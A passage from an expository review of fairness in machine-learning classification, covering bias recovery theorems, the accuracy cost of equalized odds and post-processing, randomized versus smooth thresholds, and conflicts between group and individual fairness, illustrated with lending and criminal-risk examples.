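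The theorem applies equal opportunity during training, and post-processing can match it only if the trained model provides a useful score. In the example with 3,600 applicants, a model with only yes-or-no outputs rejects all of Group B. Post-processing those outputs cannot identify the good applicants, so at most it can accept people from Group B at random. A well-trained score still distinguishes them, because people in Group B whom the best classifier would accept have a 40% chance of being recorded as positive (100 of 250), while the others have a 14% chance (50 of 350). Lowering Group B's threshold from 50% to, say, 30% restores the best classifier.

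### Bias that keeps scores in order

Sharma and Deshpande, in the 2024 revision of their paper, explain why changing a threshold can be enough. Let s be the true probability that a person from Group B is positive, given their features. After Blum and Stangl's biases, the probability that the records list that person as positive is

(1 − ν)s / (s + c(1 − s)), where c = β₋/β₊.

In the example, no negatives are missing and one third of the positives remain, so c is 3. The formula turns a true probability of ⅔ into 40% and one of ⅓ into 14%. A higher true probability always gives a higher recorded one, so the bias lowers Group B's scores but keeps its members in the same order.

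Under equal opportunity, the most accurate classifier uses one threshold per group. The bias preserves the ranking of people within Group B, so a threshold on the group's recorded score is also a threshold on its true score. Every true probability in the example is either ⅓ or ⅔, so any threshold between those values produces the same decisions as the best classifier, and the fairness constraint only has to move the threshold into that range.

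Sharma and Deshpande use this argument to prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Blum and Stangl had noted this themselves, but the new proof extends more easily to other cases. For example, the noise can vary from person to person up to a fixed maximum, as long as the best classifier still has equal true positive rates. The proof also covers repeated bias. Suppose Group B is 40% of the population, the noise is one third, and each round of record-keeping mislabels 10% of the remaining recorded positives. Equal opportunity then recovers the best classifier after nine rounds but not after ten.

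Most real populations have no gap in the middle of the probability scale, so Sharma and Deshpande let the best classifier decline to decide about uncertain people, who might go to a human reviewer. If it declines whenever the true probability is between 20% and 80%, the fair classifier trained on biased data matches its decisions about everyone else, under the same conditions as before. The guarantee doesn't cover the uncertain people, who are the most affected by a change of threshold.

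Another of their theorems covers any population and any family of classifiers, but requires the best classifier to be robust, meaning that it stays the best after small distortions of the probabilities. It also allows much less bias. For a classifier that can withstand distortions of 5%, the shares of positives and negatives that remain in the data must be within 5% of each other. If nobody is missing from the data and Group B is a fifth of the population, the theorem covers mislabelling of up to 25% of positives.

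### The disagreement about statistical parity

Blum and Stangl conclude that statistical parity fails under both kinds of bias, whereas Sharma and Deshpande give conditions under which it succeeds. For mislabelling, the later result is right. Changing labels does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier continues to accept the same share of each group. The condition for recovery is then the same as for equal opportunity:

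1 − 2η − 2rν(1 − η) > 0.

If two thirds of Group B's positives in the earlier example were mislabelled instead of omitted, this value would be about 0.11, and either constraint would work.

Statistical parity can fail to repair data when people are missing from it. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, there is no noise and half of each group is positive, but half of Group B's positives are missing. A perfect classifier accepts half of Group A but only a third of the people remaining in Group B. Statistical parity requires equal acceptance rates, so the algorithm has to misclassify some people. Sharma and Deshpande state their theorem for missing people too, but their proof assumes that the bias leaves acceptance rates unchanged, which is generally false when positives and negatives go missing at different rates.

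The counterexample also helps explain why two of the fair models in Wick and colleagues' experiment overcompensated, since they enforced parity on data that lacked positives from the protected group. A designer with a complete list of applicants could avoid the problem by checking acceptance rates on that list, as the semi-supervised model did with its unlabelled pool.

### Changing the data until fairness costs nothing

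*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) changes the data instead of constraining the classifier. It calls a distribution "ideal" if the best classifier for it satisfies the chosen fairness standard exactly, however false positives are weighted against false negatives. On such a distribution, fairness does not reduce accuracy. The method looks for the ideal distribution closest to the existing data.

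When scores follow normal distributions, the data are ideal for equal opportunity exactly when the groups match in three ways. They must have the same base rate, the same distance between the average scores of positives and negatives, measured in standard deviations, and the same ratio of the positives' spread to the negatives' spread. Suppose two groups have equal base rates. In Group A, repayers average 700 and defaulters 600, with a standard deviation of 50, so the averages are two standard deviations apart. In Group B, repayers average 640 and defaulters 600, with a standard deviation of 40, so the averages are one standard deviation apart. Raising the average for Group B's repayers to 680 would make the data ideal. The groups could still differ, since Group B's overall average would remain below Group A's.

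The researchers also limit how badly a classifier trained on the ideal data can do on the original data. If D is the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another), then

difference in error rate ≤ √(2D),

gap in true positive rates on the original data ≤ √(8D).

Even a D of 0.01 allows a 14-point difference in the error rate and a 28-point gap between the groups, so the guarantee is useful only when the change is very slight.

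Sharma and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, a language model, to predict people's professions from short biographies. When they changed the model's internal representations, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates shrank in every profession. Accuracy was between 77% and 79%, about the same as with other methods of changing the representations.

The nearest ideal distribution may not be the fair distribution the data came from. In the credit example, Group B's scores might predict poorly because its members have short credit histories. Moving the repayers' average to 680 in a dataset would give a lender no new information about real applicants. Sharma and colleagues suggest using the distance D to measure bias and to guide the collection of better data. That seems a safer use of the method for lending, though D can't be used to distinguish bias from a real difference between groups.

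### What the recovery theorems assume

The recovery theorems require the best classifier to be fair before bias enters the data. Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming equal base rates and equal noise across groups. If the noise is one third in both groups but the best classifier accepts half of Group A and only a quarter of Group B, its true positive rates are 67% and 40%, even in perfectly accurate data. Equal opportunity would then rule out the best classifier and lower accuracy, as the critics of equal error rates say. Unequal base rates don't cause this problem if prediction is perfect.

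Blum and Stangl's model also assumes that all the bias is in one group and that labelling errors go in only one direction. If the records listed 10% of Group B's negatives as positives and had no other bias, the best classifier in the example with 3,600 applicants would have a recorded true positive rate of about 64% in Group B, compared with 67% in Group A. An exact constraint would exclude that classifier even though the difference is small.

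The strongest assumption is that the bias does not depend on individual features. In the same example, the data lost two thirds of Group B's positives, regardless of whether the best classifier would have accepted them. Suppose instead that the data lost only positives the classifier would have accepted. The data would then contain 100 of the 300 positives it would accept and all 150 of those it would reject. Its true positive rate in Group B would appear to be 40%, so equal opportunity would rule it out.

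Bias of this kind can also make a model rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a manager undervalues only women who have taken a career break. Of these women, 70% are qualified, but the manager records 60% of the qualified ones as unqualified, so only 28% appear qualified. Of the women without a break, 40% are qualified, and the manager judges them correctly. A model trained on these records ranks the women without a break above those with one. No single threshold for women can then accept those with a break and reject those without, whichever fairness constraint the employer uses to set it.

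## How much accuracy is lost in practice, and how much of it is due to post-processing

Equalized odds can lower accuracy in two ways. First, the best classifier that satisfies the constraint may make more mistakes than the best unconstrained classifier. Second, imposing the constraint after training may lose further accuracy, if the adjusted model does worse than one trained to be fair from the start. A better method could remove only the second loss.

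*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to separate the accuracy lost to the fairness requirement from the accuracy lost to post-processing. The best achievable combinations of performance and fairness depend on the population, how the decision maker values each outcome, and the fairness measure, but not on whether a designer uses pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing. Methods can therefore differ only in how close they come to those combinations.

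### An accurate model that post-processing cannot repair

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example of a large second cost. In the example, an ordinary feature predicts the outcome well, but the protected attribute predicts it slightly better.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 2,000 applicants and knows only each applicant's group and whether they have a clean payment record.

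| | Group A, clean record | Group A, missed payments | Group B, clean record | Group B, missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 |
| Would default | 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 |
| Share who would repay | 97% | 69% | 31% | 3% |

The most accurate rule is to accept everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, which means accepting all of Group A and nobody in Group B. The bank then makes the correct decision for 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants, or 90%, and the payment record never affects a decision.

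Suppose the bank has kept only these yes-or-no decisions and wants to adjust them to satisfy equalized odds. Every applicant in a group has the same decision, so the bank can't tell good borrowers from bad ones within a group. It can only give everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes it right half the time. If it had instead ignored group membership and lent to everyone with a clean record, it would have had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and been right 80% of the time. The constraint itself lowers accuracy by 10 points here, and imposing it after training lowers accuracy by another 30.

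Woodworth and colleagues show that the gap can be even wider. If both features predict the outcome almost perfectly, the best fair classifier is also almost perfect, but the adjusted classifier is still no better than chance.

The accuracy is lost when the model discards the payment record. If the bank had kept the four probabilities in the bottom row, it could have set thresholds of 80% for Group A and 20% for Group B, accepted exactly the people with clean records, and reached 80% accuracy by post-processing. The example is therefore consistent with Hardt and colleagues' guarantee, which applies only when the score is close to the true probability.

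Woodworth and colleagues describe two ways a model can lose this information. The first is through the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. If the loss counts only wrong decisions, distinguishing a 69% chance of repayment from a 97% chance does not reduce it. The hinge loss, another common choice, has the same problem. With squared error, or any other strictly convex loss, the best possible model keeps enough information for the adjustment to work. The second is through a limit on the model. If a linear model may use only one feature, or if the designer caps the overall size of its coefficients, training can produce a model that uses the protected attribute and leaves out the payment record, even with squared error.

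Every designer who learns from limited data has to restrict the model somehow, even though few lenders have one that sorts people by race alone. Woodworth and colleagues therefore conclude that, in general, training itself has to take fairness into account. Their procedure trains a classifier on half of the data under a loose version of the constraint, then uses the other half to adjust it by post-processing. The adjustment involves only four probabilities, so the amount of data it needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the model. They also prove that the training step is computationally intractable in general, and propose a weaker form of the constraint for which it is feasible.

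### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this second loss appears on real data. Many papers had reported methods that beat post-processing, but Cruz and Hardt argue that the comparisons had two common flaws. Researchers usually made post-processing equalize error rates exactly, while the other methods left some difference between groups. The methods also started from different models, so another method could beat post-processing because its underlying model was more accurate.

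To fix the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt extended the linear programme used for post-processing so that error rates may differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance. This can also reduce the need for randomization. In one of their illustrations, no group's classifier needs randomization when the tolerance is five points.

Cruz and Hardt address the second flaw by "unprocessing", which takes a fairness-constrained model and resets each group's threshold to the value that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose model X is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap in error rates, and model Y is 78% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises Y's accuracy only to 79%, then X's underlying score is more accurate, and post-processing X to a 5-point gap will probably match or beat Y. A more accurate underlying score doesn't guarantee this result, so Cruz and Hardt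 tested it by experiment.

They used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, such as predicting income or employment, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and a smaller survey of medical spending. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 with random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. Counting versions with two racial groups instead of four, there were 11 evaluations and 11,000 models. In each evaluation they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of fairness, and post-processed it at every level of tolerance.

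At every level, the result matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from a pre-processing or in-processing fairness method, which had evidently produced a better score. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

Gradient-boosted trees performed best throughout, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that they probably come close to the Bayes-optimal score on data of this kind, which would explain why the problem Woodworth and colleagues describe did not arise. The study covers only tabular data and methods with usable public code, and its smallest dataset has about 49,000 records. It also compares methods only with one another, so all of them could still lose a lot of accuracy compared with an unconstrained classifier. Cruz and Hardt say their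 results have no bearing on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

### Images, and models built for later adjustment

Post-processing may do less well on images. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared several methods on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS. They wanted a model whose owner could tighten the fairness standard later, for example after a change in regulation, without retraining it.

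Sakata and Fukuchi start from a theorem about how much accuracy a decision maker recovers by relaxing the fairness standard. Suppose exact statistical parity requires a threshold of 0.60 for Group A, and a small tolerance would allow 0.58. The bank can then accept the people in between, and accepting each one reduces the expected number of mistakes by about 0.18. The more people there are in that range, the more accuracy the bank regains. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model's internal representation of each person so that people whose decisions are in question have scores close to the strictest threshold. Ordinary post-processing then sets the thresholds.

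They measured success by hypervolume, the area of a plot of accuracy against unfairness that a method's results cover. Higher values are better.

| Dataset | Ordinary post-processing | Better of two methods that build fairness into training | Sakata and Fukuchi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (images) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| UTKFace (images) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Adult (table) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
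| COMPAS (table) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On both image datasets, ordinary post-processing did worse than the better in-processing method. On Adult it did slightly better, and its score was almost the same as the new method's. On COMPAS it did worse, but its results varied so much over the five runs (a standard deviation of 0.08) that the difference means little. The results on the image datasets and Adult fit Cruz and Hardt's explanation, since a model's scores may be further from the true probabilities on photographs than on a large tabular dataset. However, the experiment tested only statistical parity, and Sakata and Fukuchi leave equalized odds to future work. The hypervolume scores also can't be read as percentage points of accuracy.

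Two other comparisons used tabular data. *Where to Intervene?* trained models on artificial data with privacy guarantees and found that post-processing gave better trade-offs than pre-processing or in-processing. It repeated the test with privacy-protected data for the adjustment step too, to make sure that access to real records did not explain the advantage. *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues, 2025) compared post-processing methods for statistical parity on five datasets with five types of classifier. A method that swaps the decisions with the smallest penalty for changing them came closest to parity, while an older method that changes every decision near the threshold had the highest accuracy. But the older method also left a larger gap in acceptance rates, and sometimes reversed its direction, so part of its accuracy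 advantage comes from the unequal tolerances that Cruz and Hardt warn about.

### Public programmes with few places

The constraint itself can reduce accuracy by only a tiny amount. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the other used public data.

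| Problem | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings and similar properties, San Jose, California | A limited share of 4,500 properties | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, San Salvador | 10,000 students | Students far above the usual age for their grade, and others |
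| Help for school projects at risk of going unfunded, DonorsChoose | 1,000 projects | Poorer and less poor schools |

Rodolfa and colleagues applied equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold, so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in each group while the total number of places stayed fixed. They chose the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who turned out to be in need. When the number of places is fixed, the most precise list also has the fewest mistakes overall.

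Before the adjustment, the models in Johnson County reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for black people in need. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal. In all four problems, precision changed by no more than one percentage point, and the differences were not statistically significant. In one test across all the models trained on the Johnson County data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points, which is less than one person in a list of 500.

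Rodolfa and colleagues offer two possible reasons for such small losses, though they didn't test either. First, when places are scarce, the threshold is high, and people just below it are almost as likely to be in need as people just above it. For example, if the county gives 40 of its 500 places to people with a 45% chance of a future booking instead of people with a 50% chance, it can expect to reach two fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points. The threshold also doesn't have to move far, because many of the people near it are in need. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group.

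When Rodolfa and colleagues varied the number of places in Johnson County, precision stayed essentially the same with and without the adjustment. More places might have led to a larger loss, because the threshold would then be in a part of the scale where people in need are rarer.

These results do not carry over directly to equalized odds, because false positive rates could still differ. In the credit-score study, equalized odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity did. The size of the loss also depends on how it is measured. In San Salvador, losing one percentage point of precision means that 100 more students miss out on support, but it changes overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points because there are about 300,000 students. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' larger figures for Broward County measure violent crime instead.

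### Estimating the smallest possible loss

In most experiments, the measured loss of accuracy is partly due to flaws in the particular model. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate how much accuracy the constraint takes away without training a new fair classifier. A soft label is a probability, such as a 70% chance of repayment, instead of a yes or a no. They can use soft labels and group membership to calculate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve at a given level of fairness.

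Suppose four applicants have soft labels of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The most accurate rule accepts the first two, and its expected error rate is the average of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 25%. If a fairness standard raises the threshold for this group to 0.75, the bank refuses the second applicant. That applicant's contribution to the error rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and the expected error rate becomes 35%. The true positive rate also falls. According to the soft labels, the four applicants are expected to include 2.2 good borrowers. The bank accepts 1.6 of them under the first rule and 0.9 under the second, so the rate drops from 73% to 41%. The method repeats these calculations for many pairs of thresholds to trace the best possible trade-off.

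The researchers tested their estimate of the lowest possible error on simulated data, on photographs with labels from many people, and on the Adult census data, where a logistic regression model supplied the soft labels. For equal opportunity, every existing method they tested had a higher error rate than the estimated limit. Several were well above it even without a fairness constraint, which the researchers think may be a sign of overfitting. If so, anyone who measures the loss of accuracy from the lowest possible error would wrongly attribute some mistakes to fairness when they come from poor training.

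So far, the method covers only statistical parity and equal opportunity. Its guarantees also depend on accurate soft labels and a lot of data. According to the formula, it takes about 860,000 people, in addition to those used to set the thresholds, to be 95% sure that the estimated error rate is accurate to within one percentage point. A margin of five points takes about 34,000. These are worst-case figures, and the estimates varied little in the experiments.

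### When the loss is small and when it is large

Equalized odds usually reduces accuracy only slightly when the groups have similar base rates and the score predicts well in both. The loss grows quickly as base rates diverge, and faster still if the features are weak predictors. The table below gives the loss in percentage points for two groups of equal size, assuming that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and are equally informative in both groups. The strong score ranks a random positive above a random negative 92% of the time, and the weak score does so 76% of the time, about as often as the risk model for Broward County.

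| Base rates in the two groups | Loss with the strong score | Loss with the weak score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% and 30% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 80% and 20% | 4.7 | 12.2 |

If the score predicts better in one group than in the other, equalized odds reduces accuracy by more than this, and the loss can be considerable even when base rates are equal.

Measured losses on standard datasets are close to those at the top of the table. In Jiang and Dobriban (2025), *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, a post-processing method for equalized odds lowered average accuracy over 50 random splits of the data from 68% to 67% on COMPAS and from 79% to 78% on a census dataset with five groups. However, the method only partly closed the gap between groups. On COMPAS, the difference in true positive rates fell from 27 percentage points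 to 9, and the difference in false positive rates fell from 19 to 4.

Stricter standards reduce accuracy far more. When Jiang and Dobriban required statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together, each within five points, accuracy fell by 7 points on COMPAS and by 10 on the census data. They calculated that even the best possible post-processing, chosen with knowledge of the correct answers in the test data, would have been at most one point more accurate. Most of the loss therefore came from imposing such strict standards on that score, and very little from errors in setting the thresholds. Another combination of three standards on the census data, each within ten points, lowered accuracy by 21 points and widened the gap in false positive rates, which was not one of the three, from 9 points to 57.

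Better features can make the trade-off less important. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied property tax assessments using 26 million home sales from 95% of American counties. Assessors with little information tend to value every home too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. When the researchers added features to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness here means that tax is proportional to a home's value. The researchers didn't impose a constraint on the models or adjust them after training. Still, a lender with poor data may also be able to improve both accuracy and fairness before having to choose between them.

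With small samples, a designer can lose accuracy without gaining much fairness. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a popular post-processing tool in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data. The tool had set its thresholds on the data used to train the models. On a dataset of 395 students, one model had memorised its training data, and an adjustment meant to equalize acceptance rates widened the gap between groups from 24 percentage points to 36. When Narla set the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to less than one point. Very small groups can also distort the measured gap. The COMPAS test data included one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants, and one model's gap in error rates was 100 points with those groups and 30 without them.

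Narla also reports some of the largest losses of accuracy, up to 15.9 points for a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar. Part of that loss may come from how the tool chose thresholds rather than from the fairness constraint. It maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among positives and the accuracy among negatives, while the original models used the ordinary threshold. Suppose 90% of students pass. Predicting that everyone passes is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. A rule that is right about 80% of those who pass and 80% of those who fail has an ordinary and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Switching to that rule would therefore raise balanced accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy by 10 points, even without a fairness constraint. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

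All the losses measured in this section are losses of accuracy on recorded labels, or on soft labels that people or models supplied. Accuracy on the true labels could have risen instead, as it did in Wick and colleagues' simulations, or fallen by more. The fairness results also depend on the labels used. In Johnson County, the label was a later booking into jail, so the programme reached equal shares of the black and white people who were later booked. If police were quicker to book people from one group for the same behaviour, the programme may have reached unequal shares of the black and white people who needed help.

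## Whether equal error rates can be reached without treating similar people differently

A bank can equalize error rates and still give similar applicants within a group similar chances of a loan. But unless it accepts more mistakes, it usually can't give applicants with the same score the same chance if they belong to different groups. Some of the unequal treatment within groups comes from the lottery in Hardt and colleagues' method, which gives everyone between two thresholds the same chance, so an applicant's chance jumps at each threshold.

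### When a bank needs a lottery

If a bank has two groups whose ROC curves cross at a useful point, it needs only one threshold per group. With three or more groups, all the curves would have to meet at the same point, which Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) consider highly unlikely in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. They studied the American credit scores for four racial groups that Hardt and colleagues had used. The best solution lay on the lowest curve, that of Hispanic applicants, so they needed only one threshold, while the other three groups needed a lottery.

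Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, worked out when a deterministic rule, one without a lottery, can satisfy equalized odds. The rule may use both features and group membership. The combinations of features it accepts in each group must cover the same share of positives in every group, and the same share of negatives. If people differ in only a few recorded ways, few shares are possible, and they will rarely match across groups.

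One of their examples can be framed as a loan decision in which the bank knows only each applicant's group and whether they rent or own their home.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good borrowers who rent | 60% | 20% |
| Share of defaulters who rent | 40% | 70% |

Without a lottery, the bank can accept everyone in a group, no one, only renters or only owners. Accepting only renters gives a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40% in Group A, but 20% and 70% in Group B. Accepting only owners gives 40% and 60% in Group A, but 80% and 30% in Group B. Neither pair of rates in Group A matches either pair in Group B, so the bank can satisfy equalized odds only by accepting everyone or refusing everyone. With a lottery, it can accept only renters in Group A, and accept 68% of owners and 28% of renters in Group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 60%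 and a false positive rate of 40%.

Tang and Zhang prove that a useful lottery always exists if the model predicts better than chance in every group. They simulated samples of 500 people with the proportions in the table. An unconstrained model was 71% accurate, but its error rates differed between the groups by 100 percentage points. A deterministic fairness method reduced the gap to 34 points with 55% accuracy, and a randomized one reduced it to 3 points with 54% accuracy. The two methods also train the model differently, so the lottery may not fully explain the difference in their results.

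A bank with a detailed score can sometimes avoid the lottery, but only in a contrived way. In the earlier example, applicants with scores between 600 and 700 had a one-in-three chance of a loan. The bank could instead accept everyone in that range whose score is a multiple of three. The error rates would be about the same, but someone with a score of 651 would always get a loan and someone with 652 never would. That treats similar people less alike than the lottery, which gives them both the same chance.

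Lotteries also have a practical weakness. Tang and Zhang point out that an applicant could ask the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. Someone with a one-in-three chance each time would have an 87% chance of approval within five attempts. If everyone did this, only the lower threshold would matter, and the error rates would no longer be equal. The bank could prevent this by recording each applicant's first draw and keeping to it.

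### Replacing the jumps with a curve

In the credit data, scores run from 0 to 100. Under the lottery, white applicants who score below 25 never get a loan, those who score from 25 up to 50 have a 50% chance, and those who score 50 or more always get one. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 therefore have the same chance, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as someone with a score of 25.

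The jump at 25 breaks the Lipschitz condition, under which the difference between two people's chances can be at most L times the distance between them. Two white applicants on either side of 25 have chances that differ by 0.5. If their scores are one point apart, L must be at least 0.5, and if they are a hundredth of a point apart, L must be at least 50. The required L keeps growing as the scores get closer, so no fixed L is large enough for every pair.

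A single hard cut-off also breaks the condition, because the chance of a loan jumps by 100 percentage points at one score instead of by 50 points at each of two scores. A bank can avoid such jumps by raising the chance of a loan gradually with the score.

Small and colleagues derive several curves that do this. The simplest consists of two straight lines. Let t₀ be the score at which a group's chance starts to rise from zero, t₁ the score at which it reaches 100%, and p a number between 0 and 1. The lines meet at the score

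m = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀),

where the chance of a loan is p. This choice of m keeps the average chance between t₀ and t₁ the same as in a lottery with probability p. Since applicants are not spread evenly over the scores, the researchers still had to search for new values of t₀, t₁ and p that equalized the error rates. For white applicants, they found a curve that starts at 9.5, reaches 35% at about 37 and reaches 100% at 52. An applicant with a score of 25 now has a 19% chance, and one with 49.5 has an 89% chance.

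The repair had almost no effect on accuracy or equalized odds. In the table below, the gap is the remaining difference in error rates, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest rise in the chance of a loan per point of score.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the lottery | 82.42% | 81.48% | 82.54% |
| Accuracy with the two-line curve | 82.44% | 81.48% | 82.54% |
| Gap with the lottery, in percentage points | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
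| Gap with the two-line curve, in percentage points | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Lipschitz constant with the lottery | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Lipschitz constant with the two-line curve | 0.044 | 0.222 | 0.148 |

Before any fairness adjustment, with the most accurate threshold for each group, the gap was 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

A finite Lipschitz constant can still be large. For black applicants, the two-line curve rises from zero at a score of 20.5 to 83% at about 24, or 22 percentage points per point of score. A smoother curve based on a fourth-order polynomial reduces the steepest rise to about 9 percentage points per point, but that curve rises steadily only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

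Hispanic applicants still have a single threshold at 30, so their chance of approval jumps from zero to 100% at that score. The same thing happened when Small and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS scores, with four groups defined by race and sex. African-American men, who had the lowest ROC curve, kept a hard cut-off at 48 on a 100-point scale, while the other groups' probabilities changed gradually with the score. The group whose outcomes the score predicts worst therefore keeps the sharpest jump. The bank or court could soften that jump, but doing so would generally lower the group's ROC point, and every other group's point would have to be lowered to match.

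### Two people with the same score

The curves don't remove differences between groups. The thresholds that Small and colleagues report give these chances of a loan, first with the lottery and then with the two-line curve.

| Score | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0%, then 18% | 97%, then 78% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| 30 | 50%, then 26% | 97%, then 88% | 100%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% |
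| 40 | 50%, then 47% | 97%, then 98% | 100%, then 100% | 73%, then 82% |
| 49.5 | 50%, then 89% | 97%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 90% |

At a score of 30, a Hispanic applicant is certain to get a loan and an Asian applicant is certain not to, both before and after post-processing. For black and white applicants with that score, post-processing widens the gap in their chances of getting a loan from 47 percentage points to more than 60. At a score of 24, it narrows the gap from 97 points to about 60.

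The researchers do address one difference between groups. Under the lottery, some black applicants have a 97.2% chance of a loan, which no white applicant can ever have, and some white applicants have a 50% chance, which no black applicant can have. They propose a standard called equalized individual odds, which requires every chance available in one group to be available in every other group at some score. In symbols, for every score s in Group A there must be a score s′ in Group B such that

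p_A(s) = p_B(s′),

and the same must hold with the groups reversed.

The curves for white, black and Asian applicants pass through every chance from 0 to 100%, so those three groups satisfy the standard. Hispanic applicants can have only a 0% or a 100% chance, so the solution for all four groups fails it. Small and colleagues call the standard relatively weak. It compares the chances available to each group but not the scores people need to get them. With the two-line curve, a white applicant needs a score of about 41 for a 50% chance, while a black applicant needs about 23. One hard threshold per group would also satisfy the standard, however far apart the thresholds were.

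The claim that the curves preserve individual fairness depends on assuming that two people from different groups are never similar. Small and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that a change of group would bring different thresholds. But an Asian applicant who is denied a loan when a Hispanic applicant with the same score gets one is objecting to those thresholds. Evidence that the same score means a different chance of repayment in each group would be a better reason to treat the two applicants as dissimilar. A bank would then have to adjust for the difference in repayment, and that adjustment might not equalize error rates. Dwork and colleagues make a similar exception in their fair affirmative action, but they openly present it as preferential treatment.

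### How far a looser standard helps

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) studies the case where people from different groups can count as similar. It considers statistical parity for models that predict a number, which it defines as having the same whole distribution of predictions in every group.

Suppose a college with equal numbers of men and women predicts students' future grades. The predictions average 3.0 for men and 3.4 for women but otherwise have the same distribution. The adjustment that makes the two distributions match with the smallest mean squared change gives each student the average of the men's and women's predictions at that student's percentile within their own group. This adds 0.2 to every man's prediction and subtracts 0.2 from every woman's. If a man and a woman both start with a prediction of 3.2, his becomes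 3.4 and hers becomes 3.0.

The distance between the two students' original predictions was zero, and any L times zero is zero, so the Lipschitz condition allows no difference between their results. Xu and Strohmer prove that the optimal adjustment always breaks the condition unless the original predictions already satisfy statistical parity. The proof assumes that the adjustment has to work for every possible prediction in every group. A partial adjustment also breaks the condition. If the college moved the predictions only a tenth of the way, the two students would have 3.22 and 3.18.

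A looser version of individual fairness can be compatible with the adjustment. It requires that people whose original predictions are within a distance ε of each other have final predictions within δ. The optimal adjustment satisfies this if

largest change to any prediction ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

Two people who start at most ε apart can each move by at most the largest change, possibly in opposite directions, so they end at most ε plus twice that change apart. In the example, the largest change is 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the college needs a δ of at least 0.5.

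If the college insists on a δ of 0.3, it can still make part of the adjustment. Xu and Strohmer guarantee compatibility up to the fraction

(δ − ε)/(2 × largest change),

which is 0.2/0.4, or half of the way. The man and woman would then have 3.3 and 3.1, and half of the original gap between the groups' averages would remain.

A few extreme predictions can determine how much the college has to tolerate. The researchers predicted grades from the records of 20,454 law students and compared white and non-white students. With a linear model, a typical prediction changed by 0.272, but their upper limit on the largest change was 0.959. To guarantee full statistical parity, δ would have to exceed ε by 1.92, about seven times the typical change.

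These theorems don't cover equalized odds, but the Lipschitz condition fails for the same reason whenever a bank gives applicants with the same score different chances depending on their group, as in the credit data. A bank that counts those applicants as similar can avoid the conflict only by treating the groups alike at every score or by tolerating a gap of a stated size.

### The price of ignoring group membership

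A lender can equalize error rates and treat similar people similarly by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan, but this makes the model useless. The conflict is therefore between meeting both standards and making accurate predictions.

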